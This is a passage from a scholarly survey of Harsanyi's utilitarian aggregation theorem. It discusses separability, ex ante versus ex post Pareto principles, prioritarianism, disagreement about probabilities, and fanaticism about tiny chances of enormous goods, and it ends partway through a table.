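The theorem assumes independence for general betterness, but we can derive a sum of utilities without it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace the idea to the economist Marcus Fleming, who suggested in 1957 that the principle of personal good supports separability when combined with a dominance principle weaker than expected utility theory. We can illustrate the idea with the sum of pairwise products, which ranked (4, 4) above (1, 9) for Ann and Bob when Cat had 1, but below it when Cat had 10.

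| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Ann 4, Bob 4, Cat 1 | Ann 1, Bob 9, Cat 10 |
| Plan 2 | Ann 1, Bob 9, Cat 1 | Ann 4, Bob 4, Cat 10 |

According to the pairwise products, Plan 1 leads to the better outcome whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it seems to be the better plan. But both plans give Ann an even chance of 4 or 1, Bob an even chance of 4 or 9, and Cat an even chance of 1 or 10. If how good a plan is for each person depends only on these chances, the plans are equally good for everyone, and so equally good overall.

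The same conflict arises for any complete ranking that violates strong separability. To show this, we let a coin toss decide how the unaffected people fare, and for each outcome of the toss we choose the better option for the others. A complete ranking must therefore be strongly separable to avoid the conflict, and if it also meets the other conditions of Debreu's theorem, it can be represented by a sum. Gustafsson, Dean Spears and Stéphane Zuber have used a related pair of dominance principles, one about states of nature and one about individuals, to derive the expected value of a sum of utilities.

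This makes it harder to avoid the sum by rejecting independence. A critic of independence who accepts the principle of personal good must also deny either that a plan is better if its outcome is better in every state, or that how good a plan is for a person depends only on her chances.

### Avoiding impossible gambles

The usual proofs of Harsanyi's theorem require us to rank prospects that could never occur, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) tried to prove the theorem without such prospects, using Jeffrey's decision theory, for which Ethan Bolker had provided axioms.

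In this theory, the utility of a proposition such as "Ann goes for a swim" is the average utility of the ways it could come true, weighted by their actual probabilities if she swims. We therefore never have to imagine a gamble with invented odds. In place of the independence axiom, the theory uses a weaker "averaging" axiom. It says that if two propositions cannot both be true, and one is better than the other, then the proposition "one or the other" is between them in goodness.

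Bolker's version also has no final outcomes. "Ann swims and gets cramp" divides into cases in which she drowns and cases in which she doesn't, and each of those divides again. Some people hope to avoid Harsanyi's conclusion by applying the principle of personal good only to outcomes that are certain, but if every prospect is uncertain, the restricted principle applies to nothing. Broome thought one might still be able to distinguish outcomes from uncertain prospects, perhaps by treating complete possible worlds as outcomes.

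When Broome interpreted the theorem as being about preferences, he could prove it in this setting only with two strong assumptions. The first is that for anything that could happen to a person, there is something just as good or bad for her that everyone else regards as neutral. If the event is a nuclear war, for example, there must be something just as bad for Ann that leaves everyone else indifferent. The second is that no one's utilities have an upper or lower limit. Broome found the first assumption implausible and thought the second required "a large coincidence". He also gave counterexamples in which only one of the assumptions holds and the theorem fails.

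The assumptions are there to make people agree about probabilities. If people disagree, no general ranking can both satisfy the axioms and respect everyone's preferences. Suppose Ann and Bob make a bet in which Ann gains 10 units of utility and Bob loses 10 if it rains, and the reverse happens if it stays dry. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 80% and Bob thinks it is 20%, so each expects to gain 6. But if we weight them equally, their gains and losses cancel whether or not it rains, so the bet is no better overall than not betting, whatever the chance of rain.

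This problem does not arise for betterness, because "better for Ann" and "better for Bob" are relative to the same probabilities. The theorem then requires only that, for each person, some prospect matters to her and is neutral for everyone else. Broome concluded that he had faith in the theorem about good, but he remained cautious about the version for preferences. He suspected that the standard version might produce a sum only because it applies the axioms to impossible gambles. If betterness fits Jeffrey's theory, the sum does not depend on such gambles.

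Jeffrey's theory has a well-known weakness as a guide to choice. Suppose Ann and her twin each decide whether to cooperate. They get 5 each if both do and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the other gets 7. The twins think alike, so if Ann cooperates, her twin probably will too, and Jeffrey's theory gives cooperating the higher utility. But Ann's choice has no effect on her twin's, and Ann gets more by not cooperating, whatever her twin does. Most people who have considered such cases conclude that she should not cooperate. Broome replies that cooperating would still be better for Ann, in the sense that she would have good reason to be pleased to learn that she was going to cooperate. What is better for her can differ from what she should choose, and Harsanyi's theorem needs only a theory of what is better.

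### When some prospects are unranked

In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) keep independence but drop completeness and continuity, and show that we can still add up how good prospects are for each person. We can do this even if Ben's careers are unranked, although a weighted sum seems to require a single number for how good each prospect is for each person, and no such number exists in his case.

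Instead of single numbers, they use values that can have several parts. In one of their examples, a person cares about fame, love and money. She finds fame and love only roughly comparable. Two units of either are better than one unit of the other, but one unit of each are unranked. Money is worth having, but no amount of it makes up for a loss of fame or love. We can represent her ranking with three numbers:

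(⅔ fame + ⅓ love, ⅓ fame + ⅔ love, money).

One option is at least as good as another if it is at least as high on each of the first two numbers and, when both are tied, at least as high on the third. One unit of fame gives ⅔ and ⅓, while one unit of love gives ⅓ and ⅔, so neither is at least as good as the other. Two units of fame give 4/3 and ⅔, so they are better than one unit of love.

McCarthy and colleagues prove that a linear function of the individual values represents the general ranking if prospects that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall. If the population is finite and further principles of the same kind hold, general value is a sum of individual values. Under one of these further principles, in simple cases, two prospects that are unranked for Ann and equally good for everyone else are unranked overall. So general good can be additive even if a person's good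 can't be represented by a single number, and even if there is no limit to what some goods can outweigh.

Kurata and Nakamura's *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies incomplete rankings represented by sets of utility functions, like *u* and *v* for Ben's careers. Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon showed in 2015 that, under a version of the principle of personal good, every function in the set representing general good must be a weighted sum of individual functions, one from each person's set. But this general set can leave out some combinations. Suppose *u* and *v* also represent what is good for Ben's sister Clara. The general set could then contain only the sum of Ben's *u* and Clara's *u*. It would then be better for both siblings to be clarinettists than for both to be lawyers, although the two careers are unranked for each of them.

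Kurata and Nakamura rule this out with a principle they call Pareto*. Under this principle, if one prospect is not at least as good as another for anyone, it is not at least as good overall. They prove that if there are also two outcomes such that every function in everyone's set assigns the first a higher value, the general set must include a weighted sum, possibly with some zero weights, for every combination of individual functions.

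Pareto* may be too strong if the careers are unranked only because it is vague how creative freedom compares with security. The clarinet career scored 80 on *u* and 50 on *v*, law scored 50 and 80, and teaching scored 60 on both. Suppose that in one outcome Ben plays the clarinet and Clara practises law, while in a second both teach. The clarinet career is not at least as good for Ben as teaching, because it scores lower on *v*, and law is not at least as good for Clara, because it scores lower on *u*. So by Pareto*, the first outcome is not at least as good as the second. But if we use the same function for both siblings, the first outcome scores 130 and the second 120, whichever function we choose. Pareto* also requires us to consider using *v* for Ben and *u* for Clara, which lowers the first outcome's score to 100 and leaves the second at 120. If there is one vague question about how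 freedom compares with security, it seems wrong to answer it one way for Ben and the opposite way for Clara.

### When the principle of personal good is only nearly true

Some people think there are goods that are not good for anyone. Suppose the survival of a rare beetle makes the world slightly better without affecting anyone's wellbeing. If so, two outcomes can be equally good for everyone but not equally good overall, and the principle of personal good is false. The weighted sum may still be useful.

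In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) relaxes the principle by a small amount ε. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, its general utility may be lower by at most ε. He proves that this condition holds exactly when some weighted sum of individual utilities, with no negative weights, is within ε/2 of general utility for every prospect. Individual and general utilities must still satisfy expected utility theory exactly.

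Suppose general utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus 0.1 if the beetle survives. Then ε is 0.1. If we add 0.05 to the weighted sum, it is 0.05 too low when the beetle survives and 0.05 too high when it dies out, so it is never wrong by more than ε/2. The sum and general utility can rank two prospects differently only if the prospects differ by no more than 0.1 on the sum.

This is more reassuring the smaller ε is compared with the range of general utility. If V runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 constrains the ranking of prospects, but an ε of 1 allows any ranking, since no two prospects can differ by more than that. Someone who thinks the survival of species matters as much as everything that happens to people would need a large ε, so the theorem would do little to constrain her view of general good.

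## Should prospects be judged by each person's chances or by the final distribution?

Harsanyi's theorem needs the principle of personal good to cover uncertain prospects. Economists call this version the ex ante ("beforehand") Pareto principle. The ex post ("afterwards") Pareto principle covers only outcomes that are certain, and under it one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone. Many people accept the ex post principle but reject the ex ante one because they think we should judge a prospect by how people may end up, not by each person's chances taken separately.

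Suppose a fair coin decides how well off Ann and Bob will be.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| P | Ann 10, Bob 10 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Q | Ann 10, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 10 |
| R | Ann 10, Bob 0 | Ann 10, Bob 0 |

P and Q both give Ann an even chance of 10 or 0, and they give Bob the same chances. If only these chances determine how good a prospect is for each of them, P and Q are equally good for both, and so equally good overall by the principle of personal good. But P is certain to end in equality and Q is certain to end in inequality, which seems to make P better. (Someone could also prefer Q because P might leave everybody with nothing. She too would be judging by the final distribution.)

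The proof of Harsanyi's theorem used a pair of coin tosses with the same structure as P and Q. Anyone who denies that P and Q are equally good therefore rejects the step that produced the sum. Diamond's kidney lottery instead raised the question of whether Q is better than R.

### Which premise does each view give up?

We assume for now that a prospect's value for a person equals her expected wellbeing in it. The table compares four ways of ranking the prospects.

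| Value of a prospect | P | Q | R | Premise given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total wellbeing | 10 | 10 | 10 | None |
| Expected product of Ann's and Bob's wellbeing | 50 | 0 | 0 | Principle of personal good |
| Expected sum of the square roots of their wellbeing | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 | Principle of personal good |
| Sum of the square roots of their expected wellbeing | 4.47 | 4.47 | 3.16 | Expected utility theory for general betterness |

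The product is the two-person version of the sum of pairwise products, an egalitarian formula. It ranks P above Q because it depends on whether Ann and Bob do well in the same outcome. Greaves notes that anyone who thinks equality between people is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject the ex ante principle.

Adding up square roots in each outcome and then averaging gives "ex post prioritarianism". This view doesn't distinguish P from Q, because each person's term depends only on her own wellbeing. It conflicts with the principle of personal good when we compare P with a prospect that gives both people 4 for certain. P is better for each of them, since it has an expected wellbeing of 5, but the square-root formula gives P a value of only 3.16 and the certain prospect a value of 4. The conflict doesn't depend on inequality, since it would still arise if Ann were the only person.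 Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows that we can construct such a case for any function that gives priority to the worse off.

An ex post prioritarian could avoid the conflict by dropping the assumption about expected wellbeing. If risk to Ann's wellbeing is exactly as bad for her as the square roots imply, then 4 for certain is better for her than an even chance of 10 or 0, and all three of Harsanyi's premises can be true together. Broome explains that Rabinowicz instead keeps the assumption, and thinks we should weigh Ann's possible gains and losses one way to find out what is better for her and another way to find out what is better overall. A gamble can then be better for Ann but worse overall, even though it affects nobody else. Rabinowicz can explain this by saying that benefits matter more to general good when the person is badly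 off, and the gamble may leave Ann badly off. But it is still awkward to tell Ann that we chose what was worse for her when nobody else had anything to gain.

McCarthy's "ex ante prioritarianism" gives priority to people with poor prospects instead. It takes the square root of each person's expected wellbeing. The principle of personal good holds on this view, and Q is better than R because it shares the chances equally. However, Q has a value of 4.47 even though it is a mixture of two outcomes with a value of 3.16 each, and no expectational function can give a mixture a higher value than all of its outcomes.

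Other views combine the two approaches. In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that a person's final wellbeing and her expected wellbeing both matter, and that we should distribute the combination in an egalitarian way. Such a view can rank P above Q because P's outcomes are more equal, and Q above R because Q gives people more equal chances.

### One life and two lives

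Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2009 that weighing gains and losses within one life differs from weighing them between lives. A case from Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012) can illustrate their claim. Two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger named Teresa treats them. For each boy, full sight has a utility of 1, a considerable impairment 0.8, and a severe impairment 0.65. These are expectational utilities, so a gamble with a higher expected utility is better for the boy who faces it.

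- If only Adam needs treatment, an even chance of 1 or 0.65 is better for him than 0.8 for certain, because it averages 0.825.
- If both boys need treatment and nothing is uncertain, many people would choose 0.8 for each over 1 for Adam and 0.65 for Bill, even though the unequal option has the higher total.

In the two-person case, Bill would lose so that Adam could gain, as in Rawls's objection to utilitarianism. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think prioritarians overlook this difference from the one-person case and so fail to recognise the separateness of persons.

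Broome replies that this is most directly an objection to the conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem, which their paper never mentions. Since the premises are plausible, people who reject the conclusion should say which premise is false. He complains that Otsuka and Voorhoeve do not, and that they seem to affirm all three in different places. They appear to accept expected utility theory for both individual and general betterness. They also appear to assume that if two prospects are equally good for everyone except one person, the one that is better for her is better overall. But in replying to McCarthy, they in effect deny the principle of personal good. (Broome says only that they "apparently" hold these views, because they write about what it is reasonable to do and not about what is better.)

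Their assumption about one person leads to the principle of personal good. If each boy starts with 0.8 and we replace Adam's 0.8 with an even chance of 1 or 0.65, the change is better for Adam and the same for Bill, so it is better overall. If we then replace Bill's 0.8 with the opposite gamble, so that he gets 1 exactly when Adam gets 0.65, the change is better for Bill and the same for Adam, so it is better again. By transitivity, the two gambles together are better than 0.8 for each, although they are certain to leave one boy much worse off than the other.

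Someone who thinks 0.8 for each is better must hold that at least one of the two steps is not an improvement. She could accept the assumption when Adam is the only person whose wellbeing matters, but reject it when a change in his prospects also makes him unequal to Bill. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey defend a similar position, and they answer Broome's question by rejecting the principle of personal good for cases like this one.

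### What would Teresa choose with full information?

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that the ex ante principle can conflict with rationality. Suppose Teresa can give both boys a medicine that is certain to leave each with a utility of 0.8, or one that will leave one boy with 1 and the other with 0.65. Each boy has an equal chance of either outcome. The risky medicine gives each boy an expected utility of 0.825, so it is the better prospect for both.

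They imagine that each boy has a guardian who cares only about him. If the guardians know no more than Teresa does, both will choose the risky medicine. But if the guardians knew how it would turn out, the unlucky boy's guardian would object. Teresa does not know which boy would be unlucky, but she knows that she would choose the equal medicine for his sake whether he was Bill or Adam. So she already knows what she would choose with full information, and they think it would be irrational for her to choose anything else now.

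They change the case to show that approval based on ignorance carries little weight. Suppose Teresa knows that the risky medicine will favour Adam, while Bill's guardian still believes Bill has an even chance. She cannot justify giving the medicine by pointing out that Bill's guardian approves. His approval would not help justify it either if she could easily find out who would benefit and chose not to. They conclude that it also does not help justify giving the medicine in the original case, where nobody can find out.

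The argument assumes only that if Teresa would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, she should rank them that way now, not that general betterness satisfies all of expected utility theory. This principle doesn't determine her ranking when Adam is the only patient, because with full information she would favour the gamble if he were going to be lucky and the safe medicine if he were not. It also doesn't determine her ranking when both boys are sure to end up equally well off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can therefore accept the ex ante principle in both kinds of case, unlike an ex post prioritarian.

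Greaves notes that the conflict arises only if we also assume the Pigou–Dalton condition, which favours equality. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume from the start that Teresa is right to prefer 0.8 for each boy to 1 for one and 0.65 for the other. A defender of the ex ante principle who is more confident that she should choose what is better for both boys can give up this assumption and keep the principle of rationality. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument shows that we can't accept the ex ante principle, the principle of rationality and the assumption about equality together, but an egalitarian and a utilitarian will disagree about which one to drop.

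An ex ante prioritarian could also reply that Teresa can tell the unlucky boy she never sacrificed him for the other, since she gave both of them the better prospect. If that matters, an unequal outcome may be better when it follows a fair gamble than when she knew who would lose. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for this. Some people value equal chances only because they prevent favouritism, so for them the fair gamble makes no difference if everyone knows Teresa is impartial. Others think chances themselves should be shared fairly. On their view, the outcome to compare with 0.8 for each is "one boy has 1, and the other has 0.65 but had an equal chance of 1". If the fair chance makes up for enough of the inequality, the risky medicine would be the better choice even with full information.

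The same question arises in public health. In 2009 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. But routine screening would have helped the women who end up worst off, those whose cancer would otherwise not be detected in time. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that a doctor acting for a particular woman should not advise a test that is expected to do her more harm than good. They think a public body also has to consider how health is distributed. It could, for example, spend money on reducing false alarms so that screening was no longer expected to do more harm than good, even if taking that money from other services slightly worsened every woman's overall prospects.

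### When choices follow one another

An ex ante prioritarian keeps the principle of personal good but may act against it over a series of choices. Gustafsson gives a case in which a coin toss comes before the decision. In a version with square roots, if the coin lands heads, we can choose 4 each for Ann and Bob, or 8 for Ann and 1 for Bob. If it lands tails, we can choose 4 each, or 1 for Ann and 8 for Bob.

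After the toss nothing is uncertain, so the ex ante prioritarian compares a wellbeing of 4 for each person, which has a value of 4, with the unequal distribution, which has a value of 3.83. She chooses equality whichever way the coin lands. But before the toss, a plan to choose the unequal distribution either way would have given Ann and Bob an expected wellbeing of 4.5 each. Her policy therefore gives both of them worse prospects than that plan, which was better by her own formula before the toss, with a value of 4.24.

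She could object that the better plan was never available, because she knew she would not carry it out. Gustafsson answers that she would fail to carry it out only because she follows ex ante prioritarianism, the theory we are trying to assess.

She could instead evaluate whole plans from some earlier time and stick to the best one. In this case she would choose the unequal distribution after the toss. But then the value of a choice no longer depends only on the consequences of the remaining options, and it is hard to say which earlier time should count. If it is the first time each agent has a choice, the problem returns when Ann decides after heads and Bob decides after tails, because each would be choosing for the first time and would choose 4 for both. If it is the beginning of time, people who might never have existed may have had no expected wellbeing then.

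Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, describes an older charge of this kind. After a coin toss has decided who will get a prize, the two people's chances are unequal again, so someone who values equal chances seems to have a reason to toss another coin, and then another. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied that we should calculate people's chances at one relevant time and let later decisions depend on what has already happened, so a fair toss doesn't need to be repeated. This seems right for a single prize, where the hospital or other distributor can identify when it owed people a fair chance. It is less clear what the relevant time would be for all the inequalities in a society.

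The difficulty concerns betterness as well as choice. On McCarthy's formula, the unequal plan is better before the toss, but the equal distribution is better afterward, however the coin lands. Anyone who rejects independence for general betterness has to explain how learning the result can reverse the ranking when everyone knows in advance that it will.

### Do a person's chances depend on what we call her?

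Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, raises a problem about what "each person's prospects" means, based on an observation by the philosopher Gottlob Frege. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, but someone who doesn't know this can believe something about Hesperus without believing it about Phosphorus. They can also assign a different probability to a claim about Hesperus than to the same claim about Phosphorus.

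Her later paper, *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, gives the example of a doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. One patient, Ms Smith, has arrived, and the other, Ms Jones, is on her way. The doctor thinks Alice is equally likely to be Ms Smith or Ms Jones. A full dose would give a patient a wellbeing of 10, half a dose 4, and no dose 0. The table shows each patient's expected wellbeing.

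| | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose to the first to arrive | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half a dose each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Whether giving the full dose to the first patient is better for everyone depends on which names we use for the same two patients. It is better for everyone if we use first names, but better for one patient and worse for the other if we use surnames.

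We can create such names whenever something is uncertain. Let "Lucky" be Ann if the coin lands heads and Bob if it lands tails, and let "Unlucky" be the other person. P gives Lucky and Unlucky each an even chance of 10 or 0. Q is certain to give Lucky 10 and Unlucky 0, so under these names P and Q are not equally good for everyone.

One response is to count a prospect as better for everyone if it is better for everyone under *some* set of names. But we can usually find names that are equally likely to refer to anyone in the population. Under those names, everyone's expected wellbeing is the population's average, so the principle would always favour the prospect with the higher expected total, as utilitarianism does.

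Mahtani prefers to require that it be better for everyone under *every* set of names. This version still applies when everyone is sure to fare alike, so it still ranks P above 4 for each. But suppose Bob has 15 whatever happens, and Ann can have either 4 for certain or a gamble that gives her 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The gamble is better for Ann and doesn't affect Bob. But Unlucky gets Bob's 15 on heads and Ann's result on tails, so Unlucky's expected wellbeing is 7.5 with the gamble and 9.5 without it. The revised principle therefore doesn't imply that the gamble is better overall. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* treats this as good news for egalitarians, whose views now conflict with the principle less often. The revised principle also no longer supports Harsanyi's theorem, because the proof has to treat prospects like P and Q as equally good.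 *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024) objects to rescuing the principle in this way.

A simpler reply is that we should use only names that refer to the same person however things turn out, which would allow "Ann" but not "Lucky". Mahtani anticipates this reply by pointing out that the doctor has to consider both that Alice may be Ms Smith and that she may be Ms Jones. At least one of the names "Alice" and "Ms Smith" must therefore refer to different people in different possibilities, and nothing in the doctor's evidence favors one name over the other.

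Her answer is convincing when the probabilities measure someone's ignorance about who is who, but less convincing when they are objective chances. Before a coin toss, Ann could end up with 10 or with 0, whatever anyone calls her. Someone who defines betterness by objective chances can therefore keep the original principle. But if there are too few objective chances to guide most decisions, so that we have to rely on evidence, we still need to explain which names count.

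### When people disagree about the probabilities

Everyone in these examples accepts the same probabilities. In economics, however, the ex ante principle usually concerns preferences, which depend on each person's beliefs. In 2004, the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler illustrated the danger of relying on such preferences with a duel that both men want to fight because each expects to win.

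Suppose that, for each man, winning has a utility of 1, dying −5, and not fighting 0. If each is 90% sure he will win, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from the duel. Both prefer to fight, so the ex ante principle for preferences favours the duel. But one of them will die, and their total utility will be −4 whoever wins.

Mongin (2016) calls this "spurious unanimity". The duellists agree about what to do, but for incompatible reasons, and he argues that such agreement has no moral force. Greaves reports a related argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that people's tastes deserve deference but their beliefs about matters of fact do not.

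Mongin compares this objection with an impossibility theorem. When people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, in general no social ranking can both satisfy expected utility theory and respect all their unanimous preferences. The earlier bet on rain, from which Ann and Bob each expected to gain, showed this for a ranking that weights them equally. Unequal weights do not help, because if Ann's utility has twice the weight of Bob's, we can make Bob's stakes twice as large as hers, and the weighted gains and losses cancel again. The ranking can avoid the problem only by giving one of them no weight.

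Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed restricting the principle to choices that depend only on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The restricted principle does not apply to the duel. They proved that, under this restriction and some technical conditions, social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and society's probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities.

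The restriction excludes the duel, but agreement on a probability can also be misleading. Suppose a drug harms all patients who have both of two genetic markers, and no one else. Ann knows that a patient has the first marker and thinks there is a 50% chance that he has the second. Bob knows that the patient has the second marker and thinks there is a 50% chance that he has the first. They agree that the chance of harm is 50%, and any average of their probabilities is also 50%. But their combined evidence shows that the drug is certain to harm the patient.

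The duel is no problem for the principle of personal good, which uses the same probabilities for everyone. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that the first duellist will win. The duel is then worth 6*p* − 5 to him and 1 − 6*p* to his opponent. It is better for him than not fighting only if *p* is above 5/6, and better for his opponent only if *p* is below 1/6. It can't be better for both, so the principle never implies that fighting is better. In the drug case, we apply the principle using the combined evidence if that is the evidence we choose.

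We still have to decide whose evidence to use, and the duellists may disagree with our choice. Even if we judge that the duel is worse, we may still have no right to stop it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve suggest that respect for autonomy requires us to defer to people only about choices they have a right to make, and someone could think that two adults have a right to fight.

A common set of probabilities does not resolve the conflict over P and Q, because everyone already agrees that the coin is fair. It also does not answer the full-information argument. Adam's and Bill's guardians have the same evidence and reason correctly from it, but they would no longer agree if they knew which boy was going to be lucky.

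## Must tiny chances of enormous goods outweigh modest certain ones?

After settling whose probabilities to use, we must decide how much a very small one should count. The continuity axiom gives part of the answer. If a great good is better than a modest one, and the modest one is better than nothing, then a small enough chance of the great good is worse than the modest good for certain.

Continuity requires that some chance of saving Ann's life be small enough to be worse than curing one headache. It therefore excludes lexical superiority, such as the view that even the smallest chance of saving her is better than curing any number of headaches. For the same reason, it excludes an absolute duty never to risk killing an innocent person.

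Someone who thinks lives matter in a different way from headaches can accept the weaker claim that saving a life for certain is better than curing any number of headaches. Suppose curing *n* headaches has a utility of *n*/(*n* + 1) and saving Ann has a utility of 10. The utility of curing headaches never reaches 1, so saving Ann for certain is better, however many headaches could be cured instead. But a 5% chance of saving her has an expected utility of 0.5, which is less than the 0.67 from curing two headaches for certain. This ranking satisfies continuity because there is a limit to how much good curing headaches can do.

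### Adding lives without limit

Continuity implies that, for a fixed prize, a small enough chance of winning it is worse than a modest certain good. But if value is additive across people and there is no limit to how many people there could be, then for any fixed chance, however small, a large enough prize makes the gamble better. Suppose each further good life adds one unit of value. Creating a thousand good lives for certain is worth 1,000, while a one-in-a-billion chance of creating two trillion has an expected value of 2,000, so the gamble is better.

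Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can give to one of two charities. Giving to the first would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The second does speculative research that might, in the distant future, allow blissful minds to run on an exotic form of matter. If enough lives were at stake, giving to the second would have the higher expected value, even if the donation had only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making the research succeed.

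Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory "reckless" if, for any finite good and any chance above zero, it ranks that chance of some larger finite good above getting the first good for certain. A theory that ranks prospects by expected value is reckless exactly when it puts no upper bound on value. Prioritarianism doesn't avoid recklessness, because it gives less weight to benefits for well-off people but doesn't limit how many people can benefit.

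Additivity over outcomes does not by itself lead to recklessness. If the total *T* ranks outcomes correctly, so does *T*/(*T* + 100), which always stays below 1, and we could rank prospects by its expected value instead. Harsanyi's theorem rules this out for a fixed population, because it implies that the function whose expected value ranks prospects is itself a sum of individual utilities. That sum is unbounded if at least one person's utility is unbounded.

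### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on her deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her ten years instead, with a probability of 0.999. Each later trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.368 |
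| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.00005 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, since she gives up a thousandth of her chance for ten times as many years. But if she makes all of them, she will almost certainly die that night. We could tell the same story about the number of lives saved, which would make it a problem for general betterness.

She could accept every trade, which is reckless. She could refuse at some point, however large the devil made the next prize, which Beckstead and Thomas call "timid". Or she could give up transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. These are the only possible responses. Suppose some larger prize always makes up for a slight reduction in probability. Then a finite number of such reductions leads from certainty to any chance above zero, and transitivity implies that the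 last ticket is better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think their paradox could reasonably make someone more confident that it fails. If betterness is not transitive, no function can represent it.

A timid theory can put an upper limit on utility, like the limit that avoided a cycle of pains. Suppose *y* years have a utility of *y*/(*y* + 100). The first five trades are then improvements, and they raise the prize to 100,000 years, which has a utility just above 0.999. The next ticket multiplies the probability of winning by 0.999. Since any number of years has a utility below 1, that ticket is worse however long a life it offers.

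Refusing is harder to defend when the original prize was already unlikely. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We change it so that a win saves 10,000 lives in 99% of cases and 999 in the rest. We then repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. Each change seems a clear improvement, since it has only a 0.1% chance of saving fewer lives, and then only one fewer. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If no number of lives can make up for the drop from 10% to 9.9%, at least one of these changes was not an improvement.

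A bound also requires extreme caution when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose a coin toss will give someone 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. We could raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years by adding one second to the misery. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to the bound, this change makes the prospect worse.

Some philosophers, including Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton, have proposed ignoring very small probabilities instead of limiting value. The simplest version violates independence. Saving a hundred people is better than saving one, so by independence a tiny chance of saving a hundred is better than the same chance of saving one. But if we ignore both chances, the prospects are equally good. The rule's results also depend on how finely we describe outcomes, because ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability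 small enough to ignore.

### Lives that our choices do not affect

Bounding utility keeps all the axioms of expected utility theory, but it conflicts with separability, the principle that we can rank what happens to some people without considering how others fare. Suppose the utility of an outcome is *T*/(*T* + 100), where *T* is the number of good lives that ever exist. We can create 100 good lives for certain, or take an even chance of creating 400 or none. If there are no other good lives, the certain option has the higher expected utility, 0.5 against 0.4. If there are 1,000 others, the gamble has the higher expected utility, about 0.921 against 0.917, even though neither option affects those 1,000 lives.

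| Good lives elsewhere | 100 lives for certain | Even chance of 400 or none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.99020 | 0.99029 |

The safe option is better if nobody else ever exists, and the gamble is better if there are 10,000 good lives in ancient Egypt or a distant galaxy. More lives are always better on this view, so separability still holds for outcomes that are certain, but it fails for prospects.

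One further life adds about 0.01 to the utility of an empty world, but only about a ten-thousandth of that to a world that has already had 10,000 lives. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this can make a long shot attractive, which the bound was supposed to prevent. In their example, people in a utopia have good records of a happy past but can't exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. Suppose, in a similar case, that records show 10,000 good past lives, with a 99% chance that they are true and a 1% chance that nobody has lived before. We must choose between an option that saves 100 people only if the records are true and one that saves one person only if they are false. On the formula above, the second option is slightly better, although it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, likewise argues that we cannot satisfy intuitions against such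 long shots in full generality.

A different bounded function, 1 − 2^(−*T*/100), avoids the reversal in the table, because lives elsewhere shrink every difference in utility by the same factor. But Beckstead and Thomas have another argument that applies to any timid theory. It assumes that the number of lives elsewhere is uncertain. Let *p* be a trillion times *q*, and *N* a trillion times *n*.

| | Probability *p* | Probability *q* | Otherwise |
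|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a distant galaxy | *n* | 0 | 0 |
| Lives added by Policy 1 | *N* | 0 | 0 |
| Lives added by Policy 2 | 0 | *n* | 0 |
| Total under Policy 1 | *n* + *N* | 0 | 0 |
| Total under Policy 2 | *n* | *n* | 0 |

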